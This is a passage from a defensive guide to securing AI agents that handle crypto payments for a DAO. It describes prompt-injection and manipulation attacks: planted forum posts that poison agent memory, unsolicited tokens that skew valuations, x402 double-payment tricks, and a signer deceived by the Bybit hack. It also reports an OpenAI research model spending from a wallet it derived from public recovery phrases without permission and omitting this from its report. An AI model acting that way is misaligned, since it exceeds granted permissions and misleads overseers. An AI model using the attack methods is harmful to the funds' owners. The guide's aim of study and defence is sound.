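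0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. According to BeInCrypto, a group called the DRB Task Force didn't dispute the 80% but objected to Bankr's account of what happened. The group called the case theft and said the attacker had offered to return the money only after community members identified him. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker would keep some of the tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. Based on the figures above, the remaining 20% was worth about $30,000 to $40,000.

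Most of the money came back even though the transfer was final and the attacker had used a pseudonym. But a DAO can't plan on this, because the recovery depended on volunteers identifying a careless thief.

### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets. It stopped all trading and transfers and promised to repay the losses. There is little evidence that this was a repeat of the Grok theft, although several news reports presented it that way.

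In a post reproduced in The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026), Yu Xian, a co-founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, attributed the breach to misplaced trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. The post cites a reply from the bot's own account, which publishes both company announcements and the bot's answers to users. The diagnosis is weak evidence, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", because a language model may have generated it about its own failure.

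The mechanism also doesn't explain how the attacker could have reached 14 other wallets. An order from Grok's account should have been able to spend only from Grok's wallet, so the attacker would have needed another flaw.

Other details suggest stolen keys. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that one victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost ether but not his other tokens, and found no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bankr warned users that the attacker might have a private key or recovery phrase, and advised them to create new wallets on a clean device and check for malware. An attacker who had the keys would not have needed to trick a model. Until Bankr or an investigator publishes a technical account, the breach shouldn't count as an example of prompt injection.

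The size of the loss is just as unclear. The Cryptonomist (2026) gives a total of $150,000, and The Merkle gives at least $170,000. Bitcoinist reports that some users claimed to have lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. If more than one of them was right, the total would be much higher. Yu found $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker, though some of that money could have come from elsewhere.

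### A model that found its own wallet

An agent can also misuse a wallet when no attacker is involved. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family to update a prototype trading app and deploy its smart contracts on Sepolia, a test network where deployment still requires a small fee. OpenAI had not provided a funded wallet or given the model permission to spend from any account it might find.

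Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model first tried to get free test tokens from developer services and failed. It then turned to recovery phrases, which are lists of words from which wallet software calculates private keys. Some phrases are public because developers share them for testing. The model wrote a script that calculated the accounts for common phrases, checked 362 addresses, and found one with enough test ether. It paid the fee from that account and finished the task.

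Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's reasoning about whether using the funds was ethical. The model had concluded that they were "effectively abandoned" and had no value. The model's final report left out both the public phrase and the spending. OpenAI found the incident on 25 September in an audit of earlier runs.

The incident was less serious than the headlines about robbery suggest, because the tokens had no cash value and anyone could have calculated the key. It also involved a research model with live internet access, and one published case can't show how often such incidents happen. The model's reasoning should still worry a treasury team, because it considered whether its action would cause harm instead of whether it had permission, and then decided for itself. It happened to be roughly right about the value of the tokens.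 An agent that found a real key in a forgotten file, as the PocketOS agent found a token, could reason in the same way and be wrong.

The incident also shows that withholding a wallet doesn't stop an agent from spending crypto, because an agent that can run code and reach the internet can use any key it finds or calculates. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI responded by blocking live internet access in similar cases and adding monitoring that alerts security staff if a model gets online anyway.

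### What the DAO should change

The treasury agent reads the DAO's governance forum, which anyone can join. A member could post a proposal for a $20,000 translation budget and include, halfway down, a passage written to look like a record of past treasury decisions, with a new payment address for the developers. Even if the proposal fails, an agent that saves a summary of what it reads could still have the false record in memory when it pays the developers three weeks later, as in ElizaOS.

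The DAO can avoid this by using separate agents for the forum and the treasury. The forum agent can read posts, summarise proposals and answer members' questions, but it should have no wallet and share no memory with the treasury agent. The treasury agent should get members' decisions from the voting contract, which can record the recipient, token and amount of each approved payment as separate fields. Ordinary software can read those fields, so no model has to interpret prose. Where the DAO votes on text alone, people should convert the result into these fields and check one another's work.

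An agent should not treat the text of a proposal as instructions, even after the proposal passes, because members who approved a translation budget did not approve every sentence in the document. An attacker with enough voting tokens can also pass a hostile payment under the normal rules, and the agent will carry it out. Large payments therefore need a delay or a human check regardless of the vote.

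The same separation matters more if DAO members let the agent vote on their behalf, because a vote can authorise a much larger payment than the agent could make alone. In CrAIBench's DAO tasks, agents followed instructions in planted text when voting.

An attacker can trick an agent into making bad trades by sending it tokens it didn't request. Suppose the DAO keeps half of its $5 million treasury in ether and half in stablecoins. An attacker creates a worthless token, pushes its quoted price to $1 with a few small trades, and sends a million units to the treasury. If the agent counts them, it values the treasury at $6 million, concludes that it should hold $3 million in ether, and spends $500,000 of stablecoins on ether the DAO didn't want. The attacker can profit by buying ether just before the agent does. Trying to sell the worthless token could be worse, because the agent might have to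 interact with a malicious smart contract. The software that values the treasury should therefore count only tokens on a list the members have approved, and no token that arrives from outside should change what the agent is allowed to do.

Patlan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also use many fake accounts to promote a token before an agent buys it. The treasury agent trades towards fixed targets and doesn't need to read social media, so the DAO can remove that input without losing anything.

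Payments are harder to secure because the agent has to make them. A fixed list of approved addresses would have stopped both the ElizaOS transfers and the Grok theft. Patlan and colleagues object that such lists are awkward for people who often pay new addresses, and that an attacker might alter the list. They would rather train models to understand their financial responsibilities. Their objections carry some weight for a trader but much less for a DAO that pays the same contributors every month. The DAO can require several people to sign before an address is added, and prevent the agent from editing the list.

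The list should be kept outside the agent's own code, so that rewriting the agent can't remove it. Bankr's block on Grok was a sound rule, but it was part of the agent's code. The team should also try a forbidden transfer after every update to check that the software refuses it.

The machine that runs the agent should hold no other keys and be able to reach only the services the agent needs. A person or a simple program should compare the agent's reports with the blockchain's record of the treasury's transactions. This would miss a payment from a stranger's account, like the one OpenAI's model made, so the software should also log every transaction the agent sends, from any address.

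Under these measures, the agent can still trade, which is its main power. It can repeatedly buy a bad token at a terrible price on an approved exchange, even at night. The DAO therefore also needs spending caps and session keys that still limit the agent when it makes bad decisions.

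## Limiting what a wallet agent can spend

The ElizaOS experiments showed that hiding the private key from a model protects the key but not the money, because the plug-in signed any transfer the model submitted. The treasury agent therefore needs a signer that can reject transfers.

### Proposing without signing

The agent can write each proposed transaction as a few fixed fields, such as the action, token, amount and recipient. A separate program with access to the key compares those fields with a policy, then signs, refuses or asks a person. Philips (2026), an engineer at a bank that serves crypto companies, suggests that the policy restrict who receives money, how much, how often, at what times and for what kind of purchase.

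The signer should build the transaction itself from the approved fields. If the agent supplies finished transaction data with a label attached, the label might describe a $400 payment while the data encodes a different transaction. Like the manufacturer's reference monitor, the signer should ignore any reason the agent gives.

This arrangement also makes the agent easier to cut off. An agent that can only propose payments has no reusable payment credential to leak, and operators can stop it by having the signer reject its requests.

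### Four ways to hold the key

**A hosted signing service** keeps the key and signs for the customer. Coinbase's service stores keys in isolated hardware, separate from the model, and lets customers limit spending per transaction and per session, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a similar service that can use a Coinbase or Stripe wallet. HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a repost of an AWS article, explains that AWS applies the budget outside the agent's code. A hostile instruction therefore can't raise the budget if the agent's account lacks permission to change it.

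**Split keys** divide the signing power into shares held by different parties, who can produce a signature only if enough of them cooperate. Eco's *Coinbase Agentic Wallets*, an article from another vendor, reports that Coinbase splits its customers' keys between itself and the customer's project, so one product can be both hosted and split. Splitting a key makes it harder to steal, but it limits spending only if at least one party whose share is necessary checks each payment before taking part.

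**A smart account** is a wallet controlled by a smart contract, which can enforce its own rules. As Algithami explains, standards such as ERC-4337 separate the power to authorise a transaction from ownership of a single key. The agent signs each request with a session key, a temporary key that works only for certain transactions. A relay service submits the request to a shared contract, which runs the smart account's code to validate it. That code can check the key's expiry date, the recipient and the amount already spent. If a check fails, the blockchain rejects the request.

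The EIP-7702 standard lets an ordinary address use smart-account code, but the address's original private key keeps its full power, so the owner still has to lock that key away. A related standard, ERC-7710, defines how one account can delegate limited powers to another. Support for ERC-7710 is uneven. According to Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference*, the company's payment service can settle payments made through these delegations, but its own agent can't sign them.

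**A multi-signature wallet** releases funds once enough named people have signed, for example three out of five. It suits rare, large decisions, and an agent can prepare the transactions.

| Arrangement | Who enforces the limit | Who can change it | What happens if that party fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted signing service | The provider's software | The customer's administrators, and the provider | An outage stops payments; a breach could expose all the funds |
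| Split keys | Each party that checks the policy before using its share | Whoever controls those parties' policies | One stolen share can't sign alone; too many lost shares lock the funds |
| Smart account with a session key | The account's code on the blockchain | Whoever holds the owner's key | A bug lets the agent exceed the limit; a stolen owner's key can remove it |
| Multi-signature wallet | The signers, since a basic wallet only counts signatures | Enough signers acting together | Deceived signers can approve anything; too many lost keys lock the funds |

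A sensible setup for the DAO is a smart account that holds the treasury, a session key for the agent, and a multi-signature wallet that owns the account. The contract enforces the agent's spending limits at all hours, members can read the rules on the blockchain, and no single person can change them.

### An x402 payment, step by step

Suppose the treasury agent buys a price report for one cent in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, through the x402 protocol. The payment goes through these steps:

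1. **The agent requests the report.** x402 checks nothing yet, but the agent's software can check that the seller is on an allowlist.
2. **The seller asks for payment.** Its server replies with the price, token, blockchain, receiving address and a time limit. x402 does not check whether the price is fair.
3. **The wallet signs an authorisation.** This names the payer, recipient and amount, sets a period of validity, and includes a random number that can be used only once. The DAO's spending policy has to apply here, because the seller can collect the money once it has the signature.
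4. **The seller checks the authorisation.** The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached, and the seller usually passes it to a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain for sellers. According to x402's *Exact Scheme*, the facilitator checks the signature, balance, amount, dates, one-time number, token and blockchain, then simulates the transfer. No money moves.
5. **The facilitator submits the payment.** The token's contract checks the signature, dates and balance again, and rejects a one-time number that the payer has already used.
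6. **The seller sends the report and a confirmation of payment.** x402 does not check that the file contains what the agent ordered.

Nearly all of these checks protect the seller. The x402 specification puts the buyer's budget management outside its scope. Version 2 lets developers run their own checks before a payment, but checks inside the agent's software don't replace a separate signer.

A variant called "upto" authorises a maximum and settles the actual charge later, based on use. Cloudflare's *x402* lists it alongside the fixed-price version. The DAO's signer should count the whole maximum against the budget until the charge is final.

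Researchers have also found gaps between these steps that cause sellers to lose out. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature covers the seller and the amount but not the item, so a buyer can sometimes pay for one item and collect another at the same price. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) got a live service to grant access 248 times for one payment.

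Another of their attacks can make the buyer pay twice. An observer could submit one type of payment authorisation to the blockchain before the facilitator did. On a test network, the buyer's payment went through, but the seller's server still returned "Payment Required". An agent that trusts this reply will pay again. The signer should look up the first authorisation on the blockchain before it approves a second payment for the same item.

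Li and colleagues also manipulated the directory that agents use to find sellers. Agents chose one server with a carefully written description up to 71.8% of the time. An agent that buys only from sellers on a fixed list would not be exposed to this manipulation.

### Many small payments

A cap of $5 on each payment still lets an agent spend $5,000 in 1,000 payments. This can happen without an attacker. Philips warns that an agent stuck in a retry loop can run up charges that look like fraud.

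The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced wallets for AI agents in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls* (2026) describes an owner's wallet that funds separate agent wallets, each with its own spending limits and approved merchants. At the time, customers could only reserve names for their wallets. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) objects that the controls apply to individual payments, leaving the customer's own software to control sequences of payments.

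Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* reports that Cloudflare's examples include an allowance of $100 a week for each employee. An allowance caps the total of a sequence of purchases, but it doesn't prevent purchases that make no sense together. For example, an agent could buy the same $2 report 50 times without exceeding $100.

A limit on each session also doesn't cap total spending if new sessions can keep opening. AWS's *Create a payment session* explains that a session can have a budget and an expiry time, and that AWS denies further payments once the session reaches either. One of its examples allows $100 over 60 minutes. AWS also offers a setting that creates sessions automatically. If a loop opened a new $100 session whenever the old one ran out, the agent could spend $1,000 over ten sessions. A company therefore also needs a limit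 across all sessions, and the agent should not have permission to open sessions itself.

Simultaneous requests can exceed a daily limit that otherwise works correctly. If $5,000 remains and two proposals for $4,000 arrive together, a signer that checks both before recording either will approve $8,000. The signer should reserve the money before signing and release the reservation only if the payment expires unused.

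### Payment without delivery

A settled x402 payment proves that money moved from one address to another. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't confirm that the seller delivered anything. The blockchain record doesn't identify the purchase either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised the same way.

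*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides a purchase into intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment, which different parties may handle at different times. The DAO can record the same four stages itself. For the price report, ordinary software would mark the purchase as fulfilled only after checking that the file covers the right token and has a recent date. If the check fails, the software should block further purchases from that seller, since x402 has no bank that can reverse the charge.

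### The DAO's limits in numbers

Suppose the DAO gives its agent these limits:

- It can send at most $5,000 in one payment.
- It can send at most $20,000 in any 24 hours.
- It can pay only twelve approved contributors.
- A new payee needs several members' signatures and becomes active after 48 hours.

An attacker takes over one contributor's wallet and manipulates the agent into paying it repeatedly. The agent can make four $5,000 payments every 24 hours. If the DAO doesn't notice until just before the end of the third day, it loses:

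3 × $20,000 = $60,000

That is 1.2% of the $5 million treasury. Without limits, the attacker could have taken everything in one transaction.

The result depends on how the contract counts a day. If the limit resets at midnight, the attacker can take $20,000 at 23:59 and another $20,000 at 00:01. A 72-hour period that starts just before midnight includes parts of four calendar days, so the possible loss rises to:

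4 × $20,000 = $80,000

A rolling limit avoids this by adding up the previous 24 hours of spending at every payment. The contract has to store recent payments, which costs a little more in transaction fees.

An attacker who doesn't control an approved wallet has to get a new wallet added to the list, perhaps by deceiving the members who sign. The 48-hour delay then takes up two of the three days, which reduces the loss under the rolling limit to $20,000. The loss falls to zero if a member sees the pending change and cancels it, so the contract should notify every member and let any one of them cancel.

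The DAO could reduce the loss by adding a monthly limit for each payee. If it pays each of its twelve contributors $5,000 a month, it spends $60,000 in total, and the attacker can take the same amount in three days through a single contributor's wallet. A limit of $5,000 per payee would cut that loss to $5,000 a month without delaying anyone's pay.

### Trades that obey the rules

The payment limits do not restrict trades, because a trade brings tokens back into the treasury. But it may bring back too few. Slippage is the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the trade gets. Suppose the policy allows swaps of up to $100,000 with 1% slippage, and the agent makes twenty a day:

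20 × $100,000 × 1% = $20,000 a day

Over three days, that adds another $60,000 to the possible loss, and every trade is within the rules.

An attacker can cause this slippage with a sandwich attack. On blockchains where pending trades are visible, the attacker sees the agent's order, buys the same token first to push up the price, and sells after the agent has bought. If the agent tolerates 1% slippage, the attacker can push the price up by almost 1%.

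A lower slippage tolerance reduces the loss on each trade, but more trades fail when the market moves. Limiting daily volume makes more sense. Twenty swaps of $100,000 add up to $2 million, or 40% of the treasury, and an agent that keeps holdings near fixed targets should rarely need to trade that much. With a limit of $200,000 a day, 1% slippage would cost at most $2,000 a day. The DAO could also suspend trading after a set loss, but it would need a price source the attacker can't manipulate, or it might not detect the loss.

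A spending limit can fail in two other ways. Some exchanges let a trader send the purchased tokens to a different address, so the signer has to check that they go to the treasury. A trader may also have to sign an approval, which allows an exchange's contract to take tokens from the wallet. An approval moves no tokens when the agent signs it, so a limit that counts only transfers will miss it. The signer should allow approvals only for listed exchanges, and only for the amount of the current trade.

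### Simulating a transaction

A simulation runs a proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state, without submitting it, and lists what would change. Before a swap, the DAO's signer could check that the treasury would pay $100,000 in stablecoins and receive at least $99,000 worth of ether. This can catch a misplaced decimal point or a contract that does something other than its name suggests.

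A simulation's result can be out of date by the time the real transaction runs, because prices move and the owner of a hostile contract may be able to change how it behaves. The swap should therefore state the minimum amount the treasury will accept, so that the blockchain cancels it if the exchange offers less.

A simulation also shows only immediate effects. It may show no tokens moving when the signer grants an approval that lets someone empty the wallet later. The signer has to check for changes in permissions and ownership as well as balances.

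Simulating a transaction helps only if the signer then signs that same transaction. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a DeFi lender. Several developers had simulated and reviewed each transaction and found nothing wrong, according to Radiant's account, quoted by DSHR's Blog (2025). Halborn's *Explained The Radiant Capital Hack October 2024* reports that malware showed them legitimate transactions while sending malicious ones to their hardware wallets, which keep keys off the computer. The program that signs should therefore simulate the exact data it is about to sign.

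### What Bybit's signers approved

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. No language model was involved, but any agent that prepares transactions for people to sign could cause the same failure.

Bybit kept the funds in a multi-signature wallet made by Safe, which required at least three signatures. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the theft. Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group, compromised the computer of a Safe developer and altered the web page that customers used to approve transactions. An archived copy from 19 February already contained the malicious code, according to Elastic's *Bit ByBit*. The page worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. For them, it did the following:

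1. It saved a copy of the routine transfer on the screen.
2. It sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet for approval.
3. After the signer approved, it attached the signature to the details of the original transfer, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

The substituted transaction called a function named "transfer" with an amount of zero. It used delegatecall, which lets another contract's code change the wallet's stored data. The attackers' code replaced the address of the program that controlled the wallet with the address of their own program. After that, they no longer needed Bybit's signatures. A spending limit enforced by the old program would no longer have applied.

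The signers' wallets could have shown what they were really signing, but not clearly. Rivas and colleagues compared the two requests and found that both consisted mostly of long strings of letters and digits. The main warning sign was a single field that had changed from 0 to 1, indicating a delegatecall, but Bybit had approved a legitimate delegatecall that January. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and later said he had not checked the data on his hardware wallet, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

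Outside investigators found no flaw in Safe's smart contracts, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025). The wallet counted the signatures correctly. But all the signers relied on the same web page, so the second and third signatures added little protection, and more signers relying on that page would probably have approved the transaction too.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers use a separate computer to calculate the transaction's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and compare it with the one on their hardware wallet. *How To Verify Safe Multi-Sig Wallet Signatures* (Collins, 2025) gave instructions for this three weeks before the theft. The check works only if the signer enters the intended transaction independently, and people who compare long strings every day may stop looking closely. Trail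 of Bits, which had no inside knowledge of Bybit's systems, also suggests controls that don't depend on signers' attention, such as disabling delegatecall, restricting where funds can go, and delaying large transfers.

If the treasury agent prepares transactions for members to sign, members should trust its description no more than Safe's altered page. A hostile forum post could lead the agent to label a transfer of control as a translation invoice. Software that the agent can't influence should decode the transaction, show its effects in plain words, and compare the recipient and amount with the record in the voting contract.

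Members also need to be careful about what they sign in advance. In April 2026, thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain unrelated to the Salesloft product. The security firm BlockSec reports that the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two of the five members of Drift's security council to sign harmful administrative transactions, then submitted them later. QuiverCrypto's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, a less established source, reports that Drift had removed the delay on approved transactions days earlier, which left no time to cancel them.

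The DAO should therefore apply its 48-hour delay to higher limits, new owners and changes to the wallet's code, as well as to new payees. Otherwise, members who sign one misleading request could remove every other limit at once. Lowering a limit or suspending the agent should take effect immediately.

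## Testing how often attacks succeed

Spending limits cap what the DAO can lose to a manipulated agent, but members still don't know how often attempts to manipulate it would succeed. To find out, the team has to attack its own deployment. The tests should cover the whole system, including the filters, permissions and signer, because a model's published score usually leaves these out.

### Designing the test

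The team starts with the highest-ranked attack paths in the threat model. For each one, it writes an ordinary task, hides an attack in something the agent will read during that task, and decides in advance what will count as a successful attack. The tests should run on a copy of the deployment with invented suppliers, a bank connection that can't pay anyone, and test-network tokens.

Testers should judge success by what changed in the connected systems. The agent's own report is not enough, since OpenAI's research model spent from a wallet it found and left that out of its report. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark whose harms include wallet transfers, does not count an attack as successful just because the hostile text appears in an email or a tool's output. Its judge is a language model that receives the agent's tool calls and evidence from the test environment. Such a judge can make mistakes,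 so where possible the team should compare the database before and after the attack.

Leaks are harder to detect because they change nothing in the database. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how testers measuring a model's hacking ability plant unique names and files that the model could see only by crossing a boundary. The manufacturer could similarly put an invented price in one supplier's file and search every outgoing message and web request for it.

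The position of the attack matters too. *INFUSE* separates attacks that testers plant in files beforehand from attacks that appear while the agent works, for instance in an error message, because an agent may trust the output of its own commands more. For the two invented deployments, some of the tests might look like this:

| Harm | Where the team plants the attack | Evidence of success | Evidence of useful work |
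|---|---|---|---|
| Payments go to a false account | A notice of new bank details on an invoice | The account number in the database has changed | The clerk has received a request to confirm the change |
| Negotiated prices leak | Hidden text in a supplier's email | The invented price appears in outgoing data | The supplier has an answer to its question |
| The DAO pays a stranger | A forum post laid out like a treasury record | The agent proposes a payment to an unlisted address | Approved contributors have received their pay |
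| The DAO makes a bad trade | Worthless tokens sent to the wallet | The agent trades on an inflated valuation | The agent makes any trade that the real holdings require |

The team should record what the agent attempted as well as what the other controls allowed. If the agent proposes a payment to a stranger in 30 of 100 tests and the signer refuses all 30, the DAO has lost nothing, but its safety depends entirely on the signer. The team should also record attacks that partly succeed, for the same reason. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), the web-agent benchmark WASP separates partial progress towards the attacker's goal from completion.

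Some tests should contain no attack, because harmless requests can also expose sensitive information, as Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested agents for leaks during ordinary use. The manufacturer could have a supplier ask an innocent question whose full answer would include another supplier's prices.

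### FrontierBreach

Few companies have run tests like these on many models, so published benchmarks are a useful starting point for choosing a model. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, released in November 2026, tests 22 models doing office work. PromptArmor took tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy from GDPval, a collection of professional work. It added attacks modelled on ones its staff had found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission.

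A selection of the results shows how widely the models differ:

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
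| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The 21 models tested before PromptArmor added Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 34.9%. The margins of error are too wide to rank models with adjacent scores near the top, such as the two Gemini models, but the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

PromptArmor labels its scores "k=5", meaning five runs per case. Repeating a case is sensible because the same attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next. The success rate could then be either the share of all runs in which the attack succeeded or the share of cases in which it succeeded at least once. If an attack had an independent 10% chance of succeeding on each run, the first rate would be about 10% and the second about 41%.

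PromptArmor's published scores are all multiples of 1/210, so they could come from 42 cases run five times or 210 cases with one verdict each. Buyers should ask PromptArmor which method it used before they compare its figures with anyone else's. Alice, another security vendor, runs each scenario three times and counts the scenario as a failure if any run fails.

PromptArmor sells security services, so alarming results are good for its business. It also says its attacks achieve the highest success rates on leading models, which means an ordinary criminal would probably succeed less often.

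### Why one model has many rates

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on agents that use a web browser succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

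Together with FrontierBreach, these tests give six different figures for Opus 5:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Browser scenarios | Successful attacks in Anthropic's software | 0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Chance of success in one attempt | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Chance of success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Shade coding attacks | Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.56% |
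| Shade coding attacks | Scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts | 13 of 40 |
| FrontierBreach | Attacks in office tasks | 10.0% |

Some of the difference comes only from how results are counted. The two Shade figures describe the same attacks on the same model, but one rounds to 1% and the other is nearly a third. A supplier can quote the lower figure to look safe, and a vendor selling protection can quote the higher one.

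Attack success also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test, attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model controlled a desktop computer, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. A company that gives an agent control of a desktop should therefore not rely on the coding score.

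Tests also differ in which protections are switched on. The Shade figures in the table are for the model alone. When Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results for hostile instructions, attackers broke 4 of the 40 scenarios instead of 13. Anthropic tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include such protections, so even results on the same benchmark aren't perfectly comparable. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, which ranked its own Opus 5 first. It has since released Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as the company's most robust model so far on the same benchmark.

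OpenAI reports the opposite, a robustness score where higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, gives OpenAI's October score for GPT-6 Sol. That score means a failure rate of 2.87%, which is close to Gemini 4 Carbon's score on FrontierBreach, but the tests have nothing else in common. VentureBeat warned against similarly comparing OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with a 31.5% attack success rate reported by Anthropic, because OpenAI used known attacks while Anthropic's attacker adapted to what the model did. Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave no figure.

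Outside tests avoid some of these problems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from its user, which made success harder. However, attackers could see the whole conversation, which made it easier.

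In the competition, attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A team that collects its attacks from weak models will therefore overestimate how well a strong model resists attack.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its success rates within 15 attacks as 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The Gemini 4 Carbon result contradicts PromptArmor's statement that FrontierBreach is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on that model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan's rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro as 64.7%, compared with 50.0%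 on FrontierBreach.

The two companies disagree about the exact rates and about which Gemini model is better, but both find the Gemini models far more resistant than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A buyer can reasonably use such agreement to rule out a model, but neither company's rates predict how often attacks will succeed in the buyer's own deployment.

### From one attempt to many

As with hostile emails sent past a filter, a small chance per attempt adds up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

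1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 2.4%, treated as a rate per attempt, 50 attempts would give:

1 − 0.976⁵⁰ ≈ 70%

At Claude Fable 5.2's attack success rate of 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 99.5%. To keep that chance below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 20,000. A criminal could spread 1,000 attempts across a year of supplier emails to the manufacturer without an obvious rise in traffic.

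Real attempts are not independent, and measured results are often lower than this formula predicts:

| Test | Rate per attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
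| Claude Opus 5, Shade coding attacks | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 scenarios |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

The formula overestimates here because the successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. In an extreme case, an attack might always succeed in one of 42 scenarios and never in the other 41. The average success rate would be 2.4%, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would also be 2.4%, because repetition doesn't help where the attack never works. But if a company's deployment matched the weak scenario, the first attempt would succeed.

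The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because it assumes that the fiftieth attempt is no better than the first. An attacker can learn from each refusal or rehearse beforehand. Gray Swan found that competitors kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that they were running out of attacks. The estimate is therefore likely to be too high for someone who keeps resending a fixed set of attacks, and may be much too low for a skilled attacker with time to prepare.

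*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for approval with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. Johann Rehberger, who runs Embrace The Red, then wrote an attack aimed at the product, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time. His sample was small, but it was enough to show that the true rate was not zero.

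Even if real attackers are no better than the one tested, a score of zero doesn't prove that attacks never succeed. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent tests with no successful attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 129 tests, that is 2.3%. Showing a rate below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 tests without a success, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested. The manufacturer can't get that level of assurance from testing, so it still needs the clerk's phone call before a bank account changes.

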